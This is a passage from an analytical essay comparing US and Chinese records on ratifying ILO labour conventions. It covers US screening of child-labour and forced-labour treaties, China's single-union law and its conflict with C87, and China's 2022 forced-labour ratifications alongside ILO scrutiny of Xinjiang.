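C105 bans forced labour used for purposes including political coercion, labour discipline and punishment for striking. President Kennedy sent it to the Senate in July 1963. The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in 1967 but then took no further action. In *Message to the Senate on the International Labor Organization Convention*, Bush (1991) asked senators to reconsider it and assured them that US law already fully conformed. He proposed two understandings, or statements of how the United States interprets a text, to remove possible ambiguities. He also said that ratifying ILO conventions helps the United States criticise governments that break the ones they have accepted. According to the White House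 (1991), business, labour and government representatives had worked on this ratification for four years. The Senate approved it by 97 votes to none on 14 May 1991 (Voteview, *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 59*).

Prison labour kept the United States from ratifying the older forced-labour convention, C29. The convention exempts convict labour from its ban only if a public authority supervises the work and does not hire prisoners out to private companies or place them at the companies' disposal. TAPILS concluded that American states' growing use of private firms to run prisons conflicted with these limits. It suspended its review and, according to USCIB in 2007, had never resumed it. The United States is bound by the convention that supplements C29 but not by C29 itself.

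TAPILS spent two years on C138 and discussed its meaning with ILO officials. In 1991 its members, including the unions' lawyer, agreed unanimously that the United States could not ratify it without changing US laws or regulations. The main federal law on children's work, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, exempts some young workers from its child-labour rules, including children on their parents' farms, newspaper deliverers and child actors. TAPILS found conflicts with C138 in the areas the act leaves out. Compliance would also have depended on state laws, which varied widely.

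C100 requires equal pay for men and women doing work of equal value. American law requires it only for substantially equal work. A city that pays its mostly female librarians less than its mostly male electricians may satisfy American law because the jobs are different, but C100 would require equal pay if the jobs were of equal value. TAPILS never formally reviewed the convention, but it noted the conflict in 1984 while checking a draft submission to the ILO.

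The same conflict nearly arose with C111, which covers discrimination at work more generally. TAPILS dealt with it by proposing an understanding that C111 does not require equal pay for different jobs of comparable worth. Clinton's *Message to the Senate Transmitting an International Labor Organization Convention* (1998) shows that the president submitted the convention on 18 May 1998 with a supporting letter that was already sixteen months old. The Senate referred it to the Foreign Relations Committee the same day, according to the U.S. Senate's *ILO Convention (No. 111) Concerning Discrimination (Employment and Occupation)* (1998). It has been pending ever since.

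A legal conflict does not explain that delay, since the government's own lawyers had cleared the convention. Employment discrimination was probably a more divisive subject for senators than child slavery, and a committee that dislikes a treaty can leave it off the agenda instead of voting it down. In October 1999, when C111 had been waiting for seventeen months, the same committee held a hearing on C182, which had arrived in August.

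### Why C182 took less than five months

The ILO adopted C182 on 17 June 1999. The president sent it to the Senate on 5 August, the Foreign Relations Committee approved it on 3 November, and the United States ratified it before the end of the year. The subject helped, because hardly anyone would defend what the convention covers: child slavery and trafficking, child prostitution and pornography, the use of children in crime, and work likely to harm children's health, safety or morals. But the subject doesn't fully explain the speed, since hardly anyone would defend forced labour either, and the United States took 28 years to ratify C105, the convention on abolishing it.

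TAPILS began reviewing C182 in the autumn of 1998, between the two conference discussions, and looked for changes to the draft that would remove conflicts with American law. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention (No. 182) for Elimination of the Worst Forms of Child Labor* (1999) includes testimony from Thomas Niles, USCIB's president, about two of the problems, which were children working on family farms and the armed forces' practice of accepting 17-year-old volunteers with their parents' consent. Niles credited a labour lawyer at Coca-Cola with solving both. The final text lets each country decide which jobs are hazardous after consulting employers and unions, and it prohibits only "forced or compulsory" recruitment for armed conflict. American negotiators also consulted the Senate committee's members and staff throughout.

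Employers had their own reasons to want the treaty. Their international federation had asked the ILO to study child labour in 1996, and Niles preferred a common approach to piecemeal measures that might apply different standards. He said trade boycotts had driven children out of Bangladeshi factories and into begging or prostitution. Meanwhile, Senator Tom Harkin, the treaty's leading advocate in the Senate, had introduced a bill to ban imports made with child labour. C182 would give employers a single international standard that would cost them nothing at home and might raise costs for foreign competitors who used children. Supporters wanted American approval before the ILO's Governing Body met on 7 November, so that they could use it there to press other countries.

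The remaining obstacle was farm work. The American Farm Bureau, the main farmers' lobby, asked the Senate committee to confirm that C182, the child-labour convention, would not affect the rules on farm work. The administration had proposed an understanding that the convention does not cover children working on their parents' farms. The committee went further and added that C182 does not change any provision of the Fair Labor Standards Act, which contains the US child-labour rules, and is not "intended to lead to a change" in one. The Senate approved the convention on that understanding.

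This was very nearly the last ILO convention the United States ratified, since only the one on mines, in 2001, has followed.

### What a ratification of this kind is worth

A country that ratifies a convention its law already meets takes on no new duty towards its workers, but it accepts the ILO's supervision and gives up some freedom to weaken its law later. If Congress legalised something C182 forbids, the United States would be in breach of the treaty and could not denounce it until the next period for doing so opens in November 2030.

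Schaefer and Pletka defend the American practice as honest. They argue that many governments ratify treaties with little intention of complying, whereas the United States hesitates to accept obligations because it takes them seriously. The private-prison finding on C29 gives this argument some support, since TAPILS reported it even though it was awkward for the government. A government that only wanted credit for ratifying could have ignored the problem, ratified the convention, and answered the Committee of Experts' questions for decades.

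The objection to the rule is that a treaty ratified under it only restates existing law. Niles told the senators that ILO conventions "should conform to U.S. law and practice before they are ratified", but a standard is usually meant to raise the law. If every country followed this rule, ratification would never improve anyone's conditions. The rule also affects other countries when the United States negotiates a text it hopes to ratify. American negotiators obtained C182's wording on military recruitment to protect US practice, and that wording now applies everywhere because every ILO member has ratified the convention, as the Library of Congress' *International Labor Organization* (2020) reported. Perhaps a stricter text would have attracted fewer countries.

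Both arguments have merit, but when countries are competing, a promise not to lower standards may matter more than either implies. A government that fears being undercut wants its rivals to raise their standards, but it also wants assurance that they won't lower them later. A treaty that only required countries to keep their existing laws would provide that assurance, if it actually prevented them from weakening those laws.

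### Child labour since 2023

Recent disputes over child labour in the United States are a reasonable test of this. AFT's *U.S. Violations, ILO Convention, Child Labor*, a July 2026 resolution by the teachers' union, reports that legislators in more than 30 states had introduced bills to loosen child-labour rules over the previous five years. Some became law. In 2023 Arkansas stopped requiring children under 16 to get a state permit before starting work, and Iowa let 14- and 15-year-olds work later in the evening than federal law allows. Ohio's legislature passed a bill to let teenagers work later on school nights, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed it, which AFT credits partly to a campaign led by the state's teachers' union.

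C182 was poorly suited to stopping these bills. It covers work permits and evening hours only if the work is likely to harm the child. Those issues are closer to the subject of C138, which limits younger teenagers to light work that does not interfere with school, but TAPILS had stopped that convention in 1991. The Fair Labor Standards Act is the main limit on the states. A state can loosen its own rules, but employers covered by the federal act must still obey it, and the Labor Department can inspect their workplaces and fine them. By contrast, when Senator Joe Biden asked in 1999 what would happen to a country that broke C182, Secretary of Labor Alexis Herman confirmed that there was no actual enforcement mechanism.

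Federal protection can also weaken without any change in the statute. AFT cites minors working overnight shifts or operating dangerous machinery in Arkansas, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin, in industries such as meatpacking and food processing. Much of this was already illegal. In April 2025 a group of organisations warned in *Joint Submission Universal Periodic Review United States America* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) that the Trump administration's cuts to budgets and staff threatened the Labor Department's enforcement of child-labour law, and that its immigration policy would make immigrant children much less likely to report abuse. These are predictions from the administration's critics. But C182 requires effective enforcement, and the Senate committee had relied on the department's broad powers of investigation when it concluded in 1999 that the United States complied. TAPILS could compare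 the convention with the law at the time, but it could not guarantee how many inspectors the department would have 25 years later.

ILO supervision has added scrutiny of US rules on farm work. The Fair Labor Standards Act allows 16-year-olds to do farm jobs that the Secretary of Labor has declared hazardous, while the minimum age for such jobs elsewhere is 18. The Senate committee had concluded that none of the act's exemptions covered work that C182 would count among the worst forms of child labor. Child Labor Coalition's *International Labour Organizaton (ILO) Experts Comment on U.S. Government Efforts* (2017) shows that the Committee of Experts was less sure and raised the point more than once. The government replied that Congress considered this work safe and appropriate from the age of 16. It cited the recommendation that accompanies C182, which lets countries permit hazardous work at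 that age if they protect and train the young people doing it.

*The Deadly Cost of Unregulated Labor*, a paper by law student Salinas, argues that the act's weaker protection for children on farms violates C182. The argument is plausible where 16-year-olds do dangerous work without proper training, though the convention leaves the list of hazardous jobs largely to each country. The understanding that the Senate attached does not settle whether the act violates the convention, since Herman had told the committee that the administration's version would not modify the country's international obligations. Supervision did not change the law, and a Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress still listed the separate age and hazard rules for children in agriculture among its findings.

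Niles assured senators in 1999 that nobody would have grounds for an ILO complaint over C182 unless American law or practice changed. The representation that AFT wants would test that assurance. If the Governing Body accepted it, three of its members, drawn from governments, employers and workers, would examine the case and could recommend changes. Neither they nor the Governing Body could compel Congress to amend the farm rules or the Labor Department to hire inspectors.

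## China and the conventions on independent trade unions

China's conflict with C87, the convention on freedom of association, starts with the right to form a union. Chinese law allows only one trade union organisation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU), which works under the leadership of the Communist Party, and every union must belong to it. This also makes C98, on collective bargaining, hard to ratify, because only the ACFTU and its branches may bargain for Chinese workers. American workers, by contrast, may form whatever unions they like, and most conflicts between American law and C87 concern what those unions may do and which workers the law protects.

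### What the Trade Union Law requires

The Trade Union Law of 1992, which the legislature last amended in December 2021, contains some promises similar to those in C87. Article 3 gives people who live on wages the right to join and form unions, and Article 10 has members elect their union committees. Other articles restrict these rights. The table compares the text in China Daily's *Trade Union Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) with C87, the ILO's *Freedom of Association and Protection of the Right to Organise Convention* (1948).

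| C87 | Trade Union Law |
|---|---|
| Article 2: workers may form and join organisations of their own choosing "without previous authorisation" | Article 12: a new union needs the approval of the union at the next level up |
| Article 3: unions write their own constitutions, choose their leaders "in full freedom" and set their own programmes | Article 10: higher-level unions lead lower ones. Article 4: all unions follow one national charter and uphold the Party's leadership |
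| Article 4: administrative authorities may not dissolve or suspend a union | Article 13: nobody may dissolve a union "at will" |
| Article 5: unions may form and join federations, which may affiliate internationally | Article 11: the ACFTU is the single national organisation |

If forty workers at a toy factory want a union, they may set one up, but they must get approval from the local ACFTU federation, which will then direct the union's work. If the federation refuses, they have no rival organisation to turn to and cannot lawfully continue alone. Article 13 comes closest to meeting C87, but it protects only unions that the ACFTU has accepted.

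According to global-labour.info, the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association asked China to amend the law in the 1990s and repeated the request in 1999 because China had done nothing. The committee objected in particular to a clause in Article 4, still in the law today, that lets the National Congress of Trade Unions write the charter for every union.

The Party's authority over unions has since become more prominent. Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Trade Union Law of the People's Republic of China* (2001) described unions as organisations that workers formed "of their own free will" and did not mention the Party, though Article 4 did. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2021) rewrote Article 2 to place unions "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". This matched the constitution of the All-China Federation of Trade Unions (2008), which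 had already accepted Party leadership and described unions as a "social pillar of the state power". The federation's revised constitution, *中国工会章程* (2018), gave unions a political responsibility to guide workers to listen to the Party and follow it.

Frank Hoffer, in Global Labour University's *Labour Perspectives on China* (2024), calls the ACFTU "a government agency sailing under a false name". This describes its political position well but is a little unfair to its other work, since the law also requires its branches to give workers legal aid and press employers over unpaid wages.

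### Strikes and the lesson of Poland

China's 1978 constitution guaranteed the freedom to strike, but its 1982 replacement does not. The political scientist Jeanne Wilson, in *Echoes of the Rise of Solidarity in Poland*, attributes the change largely to events in Poland, where strikers founded the independent union Solidarity in 1980. Her evidence is mostly about timing. In 1980 China's leaders removed four other freedoms from the constitution, including the right to put up political wall posters, but kept the strike clause. They turned against it only after Solidarity appeared. Wilson notes that the clause had little practical effect, but leaders feared that discontented workers might cite it.

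They had some reason to worry, since diplomats in Beijing counted 20 to 30 strikes and demonstrations in China in the autumn of 1980, and some workers in Wuhan and Taiyuan demanded free unions. The Party was divided over how to respond. Liao Gailong, an associate of the paramount leader Deng Xiaoping, argued that China had to reform the official unions thoroughly to avoid a similar revolt. Conservatives thought freer unions would make a revolt more likely, and in December 1980 they curbed the reformers' proposals. The argument continued for most of the decade, and as late as October 1988 an ACFTU congress called for greater independence.

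The protests of 1989 settled the Communist Party's position on independent unions. On 19 May workers founded the Beijing Workers' Autonomous Federation, which claimed 3,000 members and said it would monitor the Party's performance. Workers in at least twelve other cities set up independent unions within weeks. Even the official All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU) gave 100,000 yuan towards medical care for students on hunger strike. Deng Xiaoping thought Poland's communists had been too soft, saying, "The more they conceded, the greater the chaos." After the army cleared Tiananmen Square on 4 June, the Party purged the ACFTU's more radical leaders and reasserted its control over the federation.

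Poland's experience also helps explain why China has not simply ratified C87 and then ignored it, as other communist states roughly did. The Soviet Union ratified both union conventions in 1956 and Poland did so in 1957, and both kept their official unions. But in August 1980, the first demand of the strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard was for free trade unions in accordance with C87, which they pointed out Poland had ratified. Whether or not Chinese leaders noticed this, it shows that ratifying a convention only for show can still be dangerous to a ruling party.

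Chinese law gives workers no right to strike, but it recognises that strikes happen. Article 28 of the Trade Union Law requires the union, during a stoppage, to present the workers' demands to the employer and help "restore the normal order of production", in China Daily's translation. In May 2026 the International Court of Justice issued an opinion holding that C87 protects the right to strike, so China could not easily ratify the convention without changing its law.

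### The statement of 2001

In March 2001, China ratified one UN human rights treaty that protects independent unions, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, but it exempted itself from that protection. Article 8(1)(a) protects everyone's right to form trade unions and join the one of their choice. China declared that its application of this clause "shall be consistent with" the Chinese constitution, the Trade Union Law and the Labour Law, according to the text reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The Trade Union Law allows only one union organisation, so the declaration leaves Chinese workers no choice between unions.

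Lawyers disagree about whether China was entitled to make this declaration. Human Rights Watch argued that it is really a reservation, because the law of treaties classifies a statement by its effect, not by what the government calls it. *Is China Playing by the Rules?*, an article in the *Chinese Journal of International Law*, also treats it as a reservation but concludes that it is permissible. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which supervises the covenant, strongly urged China to consider withdrawing the declaration, and recommended that it allow independent unions and consider legally recognising the right to strike. In its *Concluding observations on the third periodic report of China* (2023), the committee asked China to remove all its reservations to the covenant. According to *Achieving decent work in China* (2023), a Leiden University thesis, the declaration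 also has consequences in China's own courts if it counts as a reservation, because the legislature does not carry provisions covered by a reservation into Chinese law.

China could not limit C87 with a declaration like the one it made under the UN covenant, which made the guarantee on unions depend on national law. The ILO does not accept reservations, and Article 8 of C87 says that national law "shall not be such as to impair" the convention's guarantees. Under the covenant, China could accept the provisions on wages, social security and health while limiting the one on unions, but it can join C87 only by accepting independent unions.

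### The government's reasons and the scholars' explanations

According to the legal scholar Sarah Biddulph's *Structuring China's Engagement with International Human Rights* (2017), China has argued in its annual reports to the ILO under the 1998 Declaration that C87 and C98 do not bind it because it has not ratified them. This argument is correct about the conventions' detailed rules but much weaker against the 1998 Declaration, under which ILO membership alone obliges a state to respect the principle of freedom of association. The argument also does not explain why China hasn't ratified the conventions. Biddulph found that China had never indicated any intention of ratifying them.

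Official statements about related treaties give a better idea of the government's thinking. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also protects the right to form unions. In its third report under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the Chinese government wrote that ratification depends mainly on when domestic conditions "have matured". It did not name the conditions, so outsiders cannot tell how close China is to meeting them. American officials, by contrast, have published lists of the laws that stand in the way of particular ILO conventions. In the same report, the Chinese government answered a question about letting individuals complain to the UN committee by saying that people whose rights have been violated should seek relief through domestic procedures.

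Scholars mostly explain China's refusal to ratify as a matter of political survival. Kent (1997), in *China, International-Organizations and Regimes*, saw a growing sense of international responsibility in China's dealings with the ILO. China did cooperate with the ILO, which has had an office in Beijing since 1985 and has advised on labour legislation and social security (ILO, 2021). But in later work, which Biddulph quotes, Kent found that China stopped adapting to ILO standards where it saw a "threat to the existing political system".

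Cynthia Estlund, a labour lawyer at New York University, argues in *Opening and Closing Valves of Labor Pressure in China* (China-US Focus, 2017) that fear of an independent labour movement has produced both reform and repression. The government raises minimum wages and improves enforcement so that workers have less reason to organise, and it detains activists who link workers at different factories. Police rarely arrest ordinary strikers, because arrests might turn a dispute over pay into a political one. In 2015, however, they detained activists who had been trying to turn disorderly strikes into negotiations. Estlund concludes that China's leaders fear organised workers far more than chaotic strikes.

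Labour cost is another possible explanation for China's refusal, but it fits the national government's conduct poorly. China built its growth on cheap exports, and independent unions might have pushed up wages and sent factories elsewhere, which would make the refusal part of the kind of race the ILO's founders feared. Cost may well matter to employers and to provinces that compete for investment. But by the government's own figures, the minimum wage rose by an average of 13.1 per cent a year between 2011 and 2015, or 9.8 per cent after inflation. Estlund notes that labour shortages were raising pay anyway, but a government mainly worried about labour costs would probably not have added to the pressure.

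WageIndicator's *Labour Rights Index 2024*, which scores countries on the text of their labour laws, gives China 73.5 out of 100 overall, including 100 for workplace safety and 0 for freedom of association. China has been willing to legislate costly protections as long as the state provides them. If the political explanation is right, a promise by its competitors to ratify C87 would do little to change China's position.

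### How the single union bargains

The ACFTU negotiates for workers, at least formally. Its branches sign collective contracts with employers, and the law requires each draft to go to the workers or their representatives for approval. By October 2008 these contracts covered more than 140 million workers, according to a union press release that Biddulph cites.

Many of the contracts involve little bargaining. The Party, the government and higher-level unions set quotas for how many contracts to sign, and local officials often met them with agreements that only restated the legal minimum. The head of a factory's union is often also a manager, or owes the post to management, which conflicts with C98's rule against employers' interference in unions. Such unions have little reason to press for higher pay, and Biddulph found that many were the last to hear about their own members' strikes.

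The most famous test came in May 2010, when workers at a Honda transmission plant in Foshan, Guangdong province, walked out over pay. They also demanded a say in choosing their union's leaders. The strike soon halted Honda's car assembly in China. Officials from the local union federation scuffled with some of the strikers at the plant. The workers won a pay rise of about a third, largely without their union's help.

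The strike led to a national debate about letting workers elect the leaders of factory unions, which would have made the ACFTU more representative without allowing rival unions. Estlund wrote in 2017 that even these modest efforts seemed to have stalled, and she blamed the same fear of independent organising. Reforms to wage negotiation went further. The International Trade Union Confederation's *2013 Annual Survey of Violations of Trade Union Rights* (Refworld, 2013) reports that 25 provincial and municipal governments had passed rules on it by 2013, but the rules left out workers in state-owned enterprises and about 60 million agency workers. Biddulph argues that the reforms were mainly meant to reduce unrest. Some moved negotiations from the factory to higher-level unions, which were less dependent on the employer but no more independent of the Party.

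### Could reform lead to ratification?

Estlund and Gurgel (2014), in *Will Labour Unrest Lead to More Democratic Trade Unions in China?*, asked whether strikes might push China to democratise its official union and so move closer to ILO standards. Vietnam soon offered some encouragement. It also has a ruling communist party, an official union federation and a history of many strikes that the official union did not lead. It ratified C98 in July 2019, and that November it adopted a labour code that lets workers form organisations outside the official federation from January 2021. Chan (2019), in *Vietnam has ratified ILO C98. How about China?*, asked whether China might follow.

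Vietnam, a one-party state, has ratified C98. The convention does not expressly require a choice of unions, so China could perhaps ratify it too if it kept managers out of union posts and let factory unions genuinely bargain. C87 has proved harder for Vietnam, which planned to ratify it by 2023 but missed that date. Its labour code also gives workers less than C87 would. The new workers' organisations it allows can operate only within a single enterprise and must register with the authorities. As late as 2024 the government had not issued the detailed rules they needed to register, so workers still largely could not exercise the right to form them.

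Vietnam also had a stronger outside incentive than China. It was completing a trade agreement with the European Union that committed both sides to work towards ratifying the fundamental conventions, and the European Parliament still had to approve the deal. China faced no comparable pressure when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, because trade ministers had agreed in 1996 to leave labour standards to the ILO. Vietnam also started closer to the ILO's position, because its law had recognised a right to strike since the 1990s.

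China's 2021 amendment to its Trade Union Law made it easier for workers in new kinds of employment, such as delivery riders, to join unions. But it also wrote the Party's leadership into Article 2, which moved China further from C87 on its central issue, union independence. Such gradual reform does not bring China closer to allowing a second union, though it may bring more workers into the ACFTU and even improve its bargaining.

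### Many vetoes and one

Both countries have refused to let an outside body judge how they organise labour. In the United States, many people can block ratification, including an employers' lawyer on the screening panel, the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and any 34 senators. Most of them object to particular changes in the law rather than to independent unions themselves. Congress could in principle make those changes one at a time, for example by extending protection to farm workers or banning the permanent replacement of strikers. American workers can also form independent unions while the treaty remains unratified.

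In China, the Party's leadership decides whether to ratify, and it objects to the main principle of C87, so amending one or two articles of the Trade Union Law would not remove the objection. China also has no independent union federation to campaign for ratification. The ACFTU, which would lose its monopoly if China ratified, was one of the two principal drafters of the law's 2021 amendment, according to NPC Observer's *Trade Unions Law of the People's Republic of China*.

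In one respect, Chinese law protects union organisers more than American law does, though the Chinese organisers all come from the same federation. In China, higher-level unions may send organisers to help workers set up a union, and employers may not obstruct them. American organisers have no general right of access to workplaces.

China's system can also change faster than America's. An American president who favoured C87 would still have to get past everyone who can block it, whereas China's legislature considered the 2021 amendment in a single five-day session. If the Party's leaders decided that independent unions were safe, ratification could follow quickly, but nothing they have done since 1989 suggests that they are close to that view.

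## China's ratification of the forced-labour conventions in 2022

China can quickly accept an ILO convention that does not threaten the Party's control of the unions. In December 2020 it promised the European Union that it would work towards ratifying the two forced-labour conventions, C29 and C105, and it ratified both less than twenty months later. C29 requires states to suppress work that people do involuntarily and "under the menace of any penalty". C105 forbids forced labour for particular purposes, including political education, economic development and racial or religious discrimination.

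### From re-education through labour to a promise to Europe

For decades the obvious obstacle to ratification was re-education through labour, a form of detention that China created in 1955 during a campaign against counter-revolutionaries. The police could send minor offenders and the "politically unreliable" to work in camps without a trial. From 1979 the term was three years, with a possible fourth. C29 exempts convict labour from its ban only if a court has convicted the prisoner, so this system clearly fell outside the exemption. The ILO began advising the Chinese government on the problem about twenty years before ratification, according to *China's Ratification of the ILO Forced Labour Conventions* (2022), an article in the *Made in China Journal*. China abolished the system in December 2013.

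Abolition removed an obstacle, but China did not promise to pursue ratification until seven years later, as part of a bargain with the EU. The EU wanted an investment agreement that would open Chinese markets, such as electric-car manufacturing, to European companies. Forced labour had stalled the talks, and the labour clause was one of the last parts the negotiators settled. The agreement they concluded in principle on 30 December 2020 committed China to "continued and sustained efforts on its own initiative to pursue ratification" of C29 and C105, according to the wording published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. EU documents reported by the South China Morning Post described a broader promise to work towards all four fundamental conventions then outstanding, which also included C87 and C98, on trade unions.

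The clause set no deadline, and critics thought it weak. A European Commission official replied that China would find it harder to justify delay as time passed, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU-China investment treaty*. The official pointed to a recent ruling under the EU's trade agreement with South Korea that Seoul had not tried hard enough to ratify ILO conventions. A government can therefore break even a promise to make an effort, although proving it may take years.

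The agreement soon stalled. In March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and one organisation over abuses in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. China responded with sanctions on several members of the European Parliament, which then refused to take the agreement further. Weinian Hu, a researcher at a Brussels think tank, still considered the labour clause a victory for the EU, because China had previously refused to make such binding commitments in trade negotiations. But in *The EU-China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment* (2021), Hu expected ratification to be slow. Article 46 of China's Criminal Law requires prisoners who can work to do so as part of their reform, and Hu thought China would have to rethink its penal system first.

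China's legislature approved both conventions on 20 April 2022, eleven months after Hu's paper appeared. The government deposited the ratifications on 12 August, and the conventions took effect for China a year later. China ratified without first completing the penal reform Hu had in mind. The *Made in China Journal* article, published between the approval and the deposit, listed a clear ban on forced labour in all places of detention without trial as a first step China still had to take. In American practice, reform comes before ratification, and the government's lawyers suspended their review of C29 when they found that private prisons might breach it.

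### Why China ratified

Europe's bargaining best explains why China chose these conventions. China had shown no hurry to ratify C29 and C105 before the investment talks, and the agreement named both. The South China Morning Post's *China to ratify forced labour conventions in 'major signal' to EU* connected the legislature's plans directly with the deal, but it also quoted an EU official who said the deal "has no chance while there are sanctions" on members of the European Parliament. If China's only aim had been to revive the agreement, lifting those sanctions would have been more direct, and Hu had recommended it a year earlier. Perhaps ratification seemed the easier concession because it did not require Beijing to back down in public.

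A visit by Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, may explain the month of the legislature's vote. She came to China a few weeks later, in May 2022, and welcomed the decision at the end of her trip. The only evidence for a connection is the timing. Her visit cannot explain the promise of 2020, and China deposited the ratifications in August, after she had left. But her office was still working on an assessment of Xinjiang, and China may have hoped to soften it. The assessment came out on 31 August, nineteen days after the deposit, and still concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other minorities might amount to crimes against humanity.

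China would still have had a reputational reason to ratify after the European deal collapsed. The South China Morning Post's *Better China-EU ties far from a done deal* argued that Chinese exporters and foreign investors had good reason to welcome ratification, whatever happened in Brussels. American restrictions on goods from Xinjiang were about to tighten, and companies that bought from China faced awkward questions from customers. Ratification could improve China's general reputation, but it could not show customs officers where the cotton in a shirt came from. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, an alliance of campaign groups and trade unions, took a harsher view in *Chinese Government Ratifies Forced Labour Conventions; Continues Forced Labour*. It feared that Beijing would use the treaties to look firm on forced labour while continuing to practise it.

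All of these motives were easier to act on because ratification probably looked like a small commitment. China's Criminal Law and Labour Law already prohibited forced labour, and the government denied that any was taking place in Xinjiang, so by its own account it had little to change. China would also have faced criticism without ratifying, because the ILO's experts were already examining Xinjiang under two conventions it had ratified earlier, C122 on employment policy (1997) and C111 on discrimination (2006). The forced-labour conventions also did not require China to tolerate an independent union that might report violations from inside the country. China did not ratify the 2014 protocol to C29, which calls for stronger preventive measures, and in mid-2022 it had given no sign of wanting to.

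The most convincing explanation combines the European offer with how little China had to give up to ratify. The offer put the two conventions on China's agenda, and the small concession helps explain why China ratified them even after the reward had disappeared. The same bargain did not move China toward ratifying C87 and C98, which would have required ending the ACFTU's monopoly.

### What the ILO had already found under C111

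The Committee of Experts published its main criticism of China's policies in Xinjiang in February 2022, two months before the legislature voted to ratify the conventions. The International Trade Union Confederation had alleged in late 2020 that China was running a "widespread and systematic" programme of forced labour in the region. Rights groups said that at least a million Uyghurs had passed through "re-education" camps, which the Chinese government described as vocational training centres for fighting poverty and extremism.

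The experts worked largely from documents. They observed "numerous indications of coercive measures, many of which arise from regulatory and policy documents", according to PBS. These included moving workers under security escort and watching them closely. This evidence has an advantage over testimony because Chinese officials wrote much of it themselves and had no reason to invent it. It reveals less about what happened to any particular worker, since an order to move 500 villagers to a factory does not show how many of them wanted to go.

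The committee asked China to repeal or revise policies that discriminated against ethnic and religious minorities in employment. According to the Save Uyghur Campaign's *ILO Deeply Concerned By China's Labor Policies Regarding Uyghurs*, it also asked China to stop using training centres for political re-education based on administrative detention. The ILO had sought much the same change to re-education through labour, which China had abolished eight years earlier. The *Made in China Journal* article argues that China had in effect revived that system in Xinjiang.

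China rejected the allegations in its report to the ILO, saying that some forces were sensationalising the issue and calling the claim of forced labour "nothing but a downright lie, a dirty trick with ulterior motives". The denial did not settle the committee's concern about the policy documents.

The experts also asked China to give full details to the June 2022 conference, as they asked only five countries to do that year, according to *NOW AVAILABLE*, a notice from the International Organisation of Employers (IOE). Britain's human rights ambassador told the conference committee that new evidence of the scale of the abuses was still emerging, according to French (2022), in *ILO Committee on the Application of Standards*. The tripartite committee "deplored the use of all repressive measures against the Uyghur people". The ILO then proposed a technical assistance mission to help China bring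 its practice in Xinjiang into line with the conventions. China had not accepted the mission by February 2023, according to Halegua and Zhang (2023), in *Opposing Forced Labor in Xinjiang*.

### The first reports under C29 and C105

The forced-labour conventions took effect for China in August 2023, and the Committee of Experts first reported on them in February 2025. Its report described two systems in Xinjiang that *Written Testimony of Dr. Adrian Zenz* (Zenz, 2024), prepared for an American congressional hearing, had also described. Many of China's critics rely on Zenz's research. One system starts with detention, after which officials give detainees compulsory training and place them in jobs. According to the Committee's report, since 2020 China had largely replaced the detention camps with long terms in ordinary prisons but had continued to send released detainees to textile and electronics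 factories.

The other system applies to villagers who are not in detention. Officials classify them as "surplus" rural workers and transfer them to factories, seasonal farm work or seafood plants, sometimes in other provinces. Local governments have also "actively guided" small farmers to hand their land to large cooperatives, which makes more farmers available for transfer. In Tibet, officials have used military-style training and visits from political cadres to move herders and farmers into road building, mining and food processing. The number of rural workers transferred there reached 630,000 in 2024.

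News outlets often presented these allegations as the ILO's own conclusions. For instance, the Tibetan Review's *UN report says China has expanded forced labour programs in Tibet* (2025) attributed the account to the ILO. But *International Labour Organization (ILO) report flags 'full extent of forced labour'*, a summary of the report, shows that most of the information came from the International Trade Union Confederation and UN human rights bodies. The experts had recorded serious allegations and expected an answer, but had not confirmed each of them.

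Whether a labour transfer is forced labour depends on what happens to someone who refuses. Beijing describes the transfers as a way to give poor rural residents well-paid work, and some workers may well have wanted the jobs. But paid work can still be forced labour under C29. Critics cite a 2014 rule in Xinjiang that listed resistance to government assistance programmes among "religious extremist activities". A farmer who knew that the authorities detained extremists had good reason to accept the job they offered him. Local officials had placement targets to meet and could face penalties for neglecting their counter-extremism duties. This is strong evidence of pressure, but it cannot show what share of the transferred workers would have refused if refusing had been safe.

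The experts returned to the subject in February 2026, only a year after their first examination. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Response to the U.S. Department of State's Notice of Request for Information* (2026) reports that, under C29, they asked China to ensure, in law and in practice, that the transfers did not impose forced labour and that nobody took part under threat of a penalty. The Coalition's *Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (2026) quotes a passage that comes closer to a finding than this cautious request: "the imposition of compulsory labour appears to specifically target ethnic and religious minorities". RealClearWorld also quotes the experts' report as calling on China to "immediately cease any discriminatory practices" against Uyghurs and other minorities.

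C29 exempts prison labour that follows a conviction, but C105 forbids it even then if it punishes peaceful political opinions. The committee therefore asked China to narrow eight sections of its Criminal Law, including those on subversion and on "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", so that they apply only to violence or incitement to violence. Alternatively, China could keep the offences as they are but remove compulsory labour from the punishment. The request concerns anyone in China whom a court imprisons for a protest or an online post, not only those in Xinjiang. It is also the clearest example of what ratification added, because the conventions on discrimination and employment policy gave the committee no comparable basis for examining this use of prison labour.

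### China's answer since ratification

Chinese officials continue to deny allegations of forced labour. The foreign ministry called them "totally groundless" in 2025. China Daily's *Forced labor allegations in Xinjiang denied* (2026) reported another denial in June 2026, four months after the experts' second report. The next day, China delivered a statement to the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of nearly twenty countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Cambodia. According to Xinhua's *China condemns tariff abuses under pretext of "forced labour"* (2026), the statement read "We firmly oppose forced labour" and then condemned the use of forced-labour claims to justify tariffs. China thus endorses the principle of the conventions but rejects other countries' attempts to act on it.

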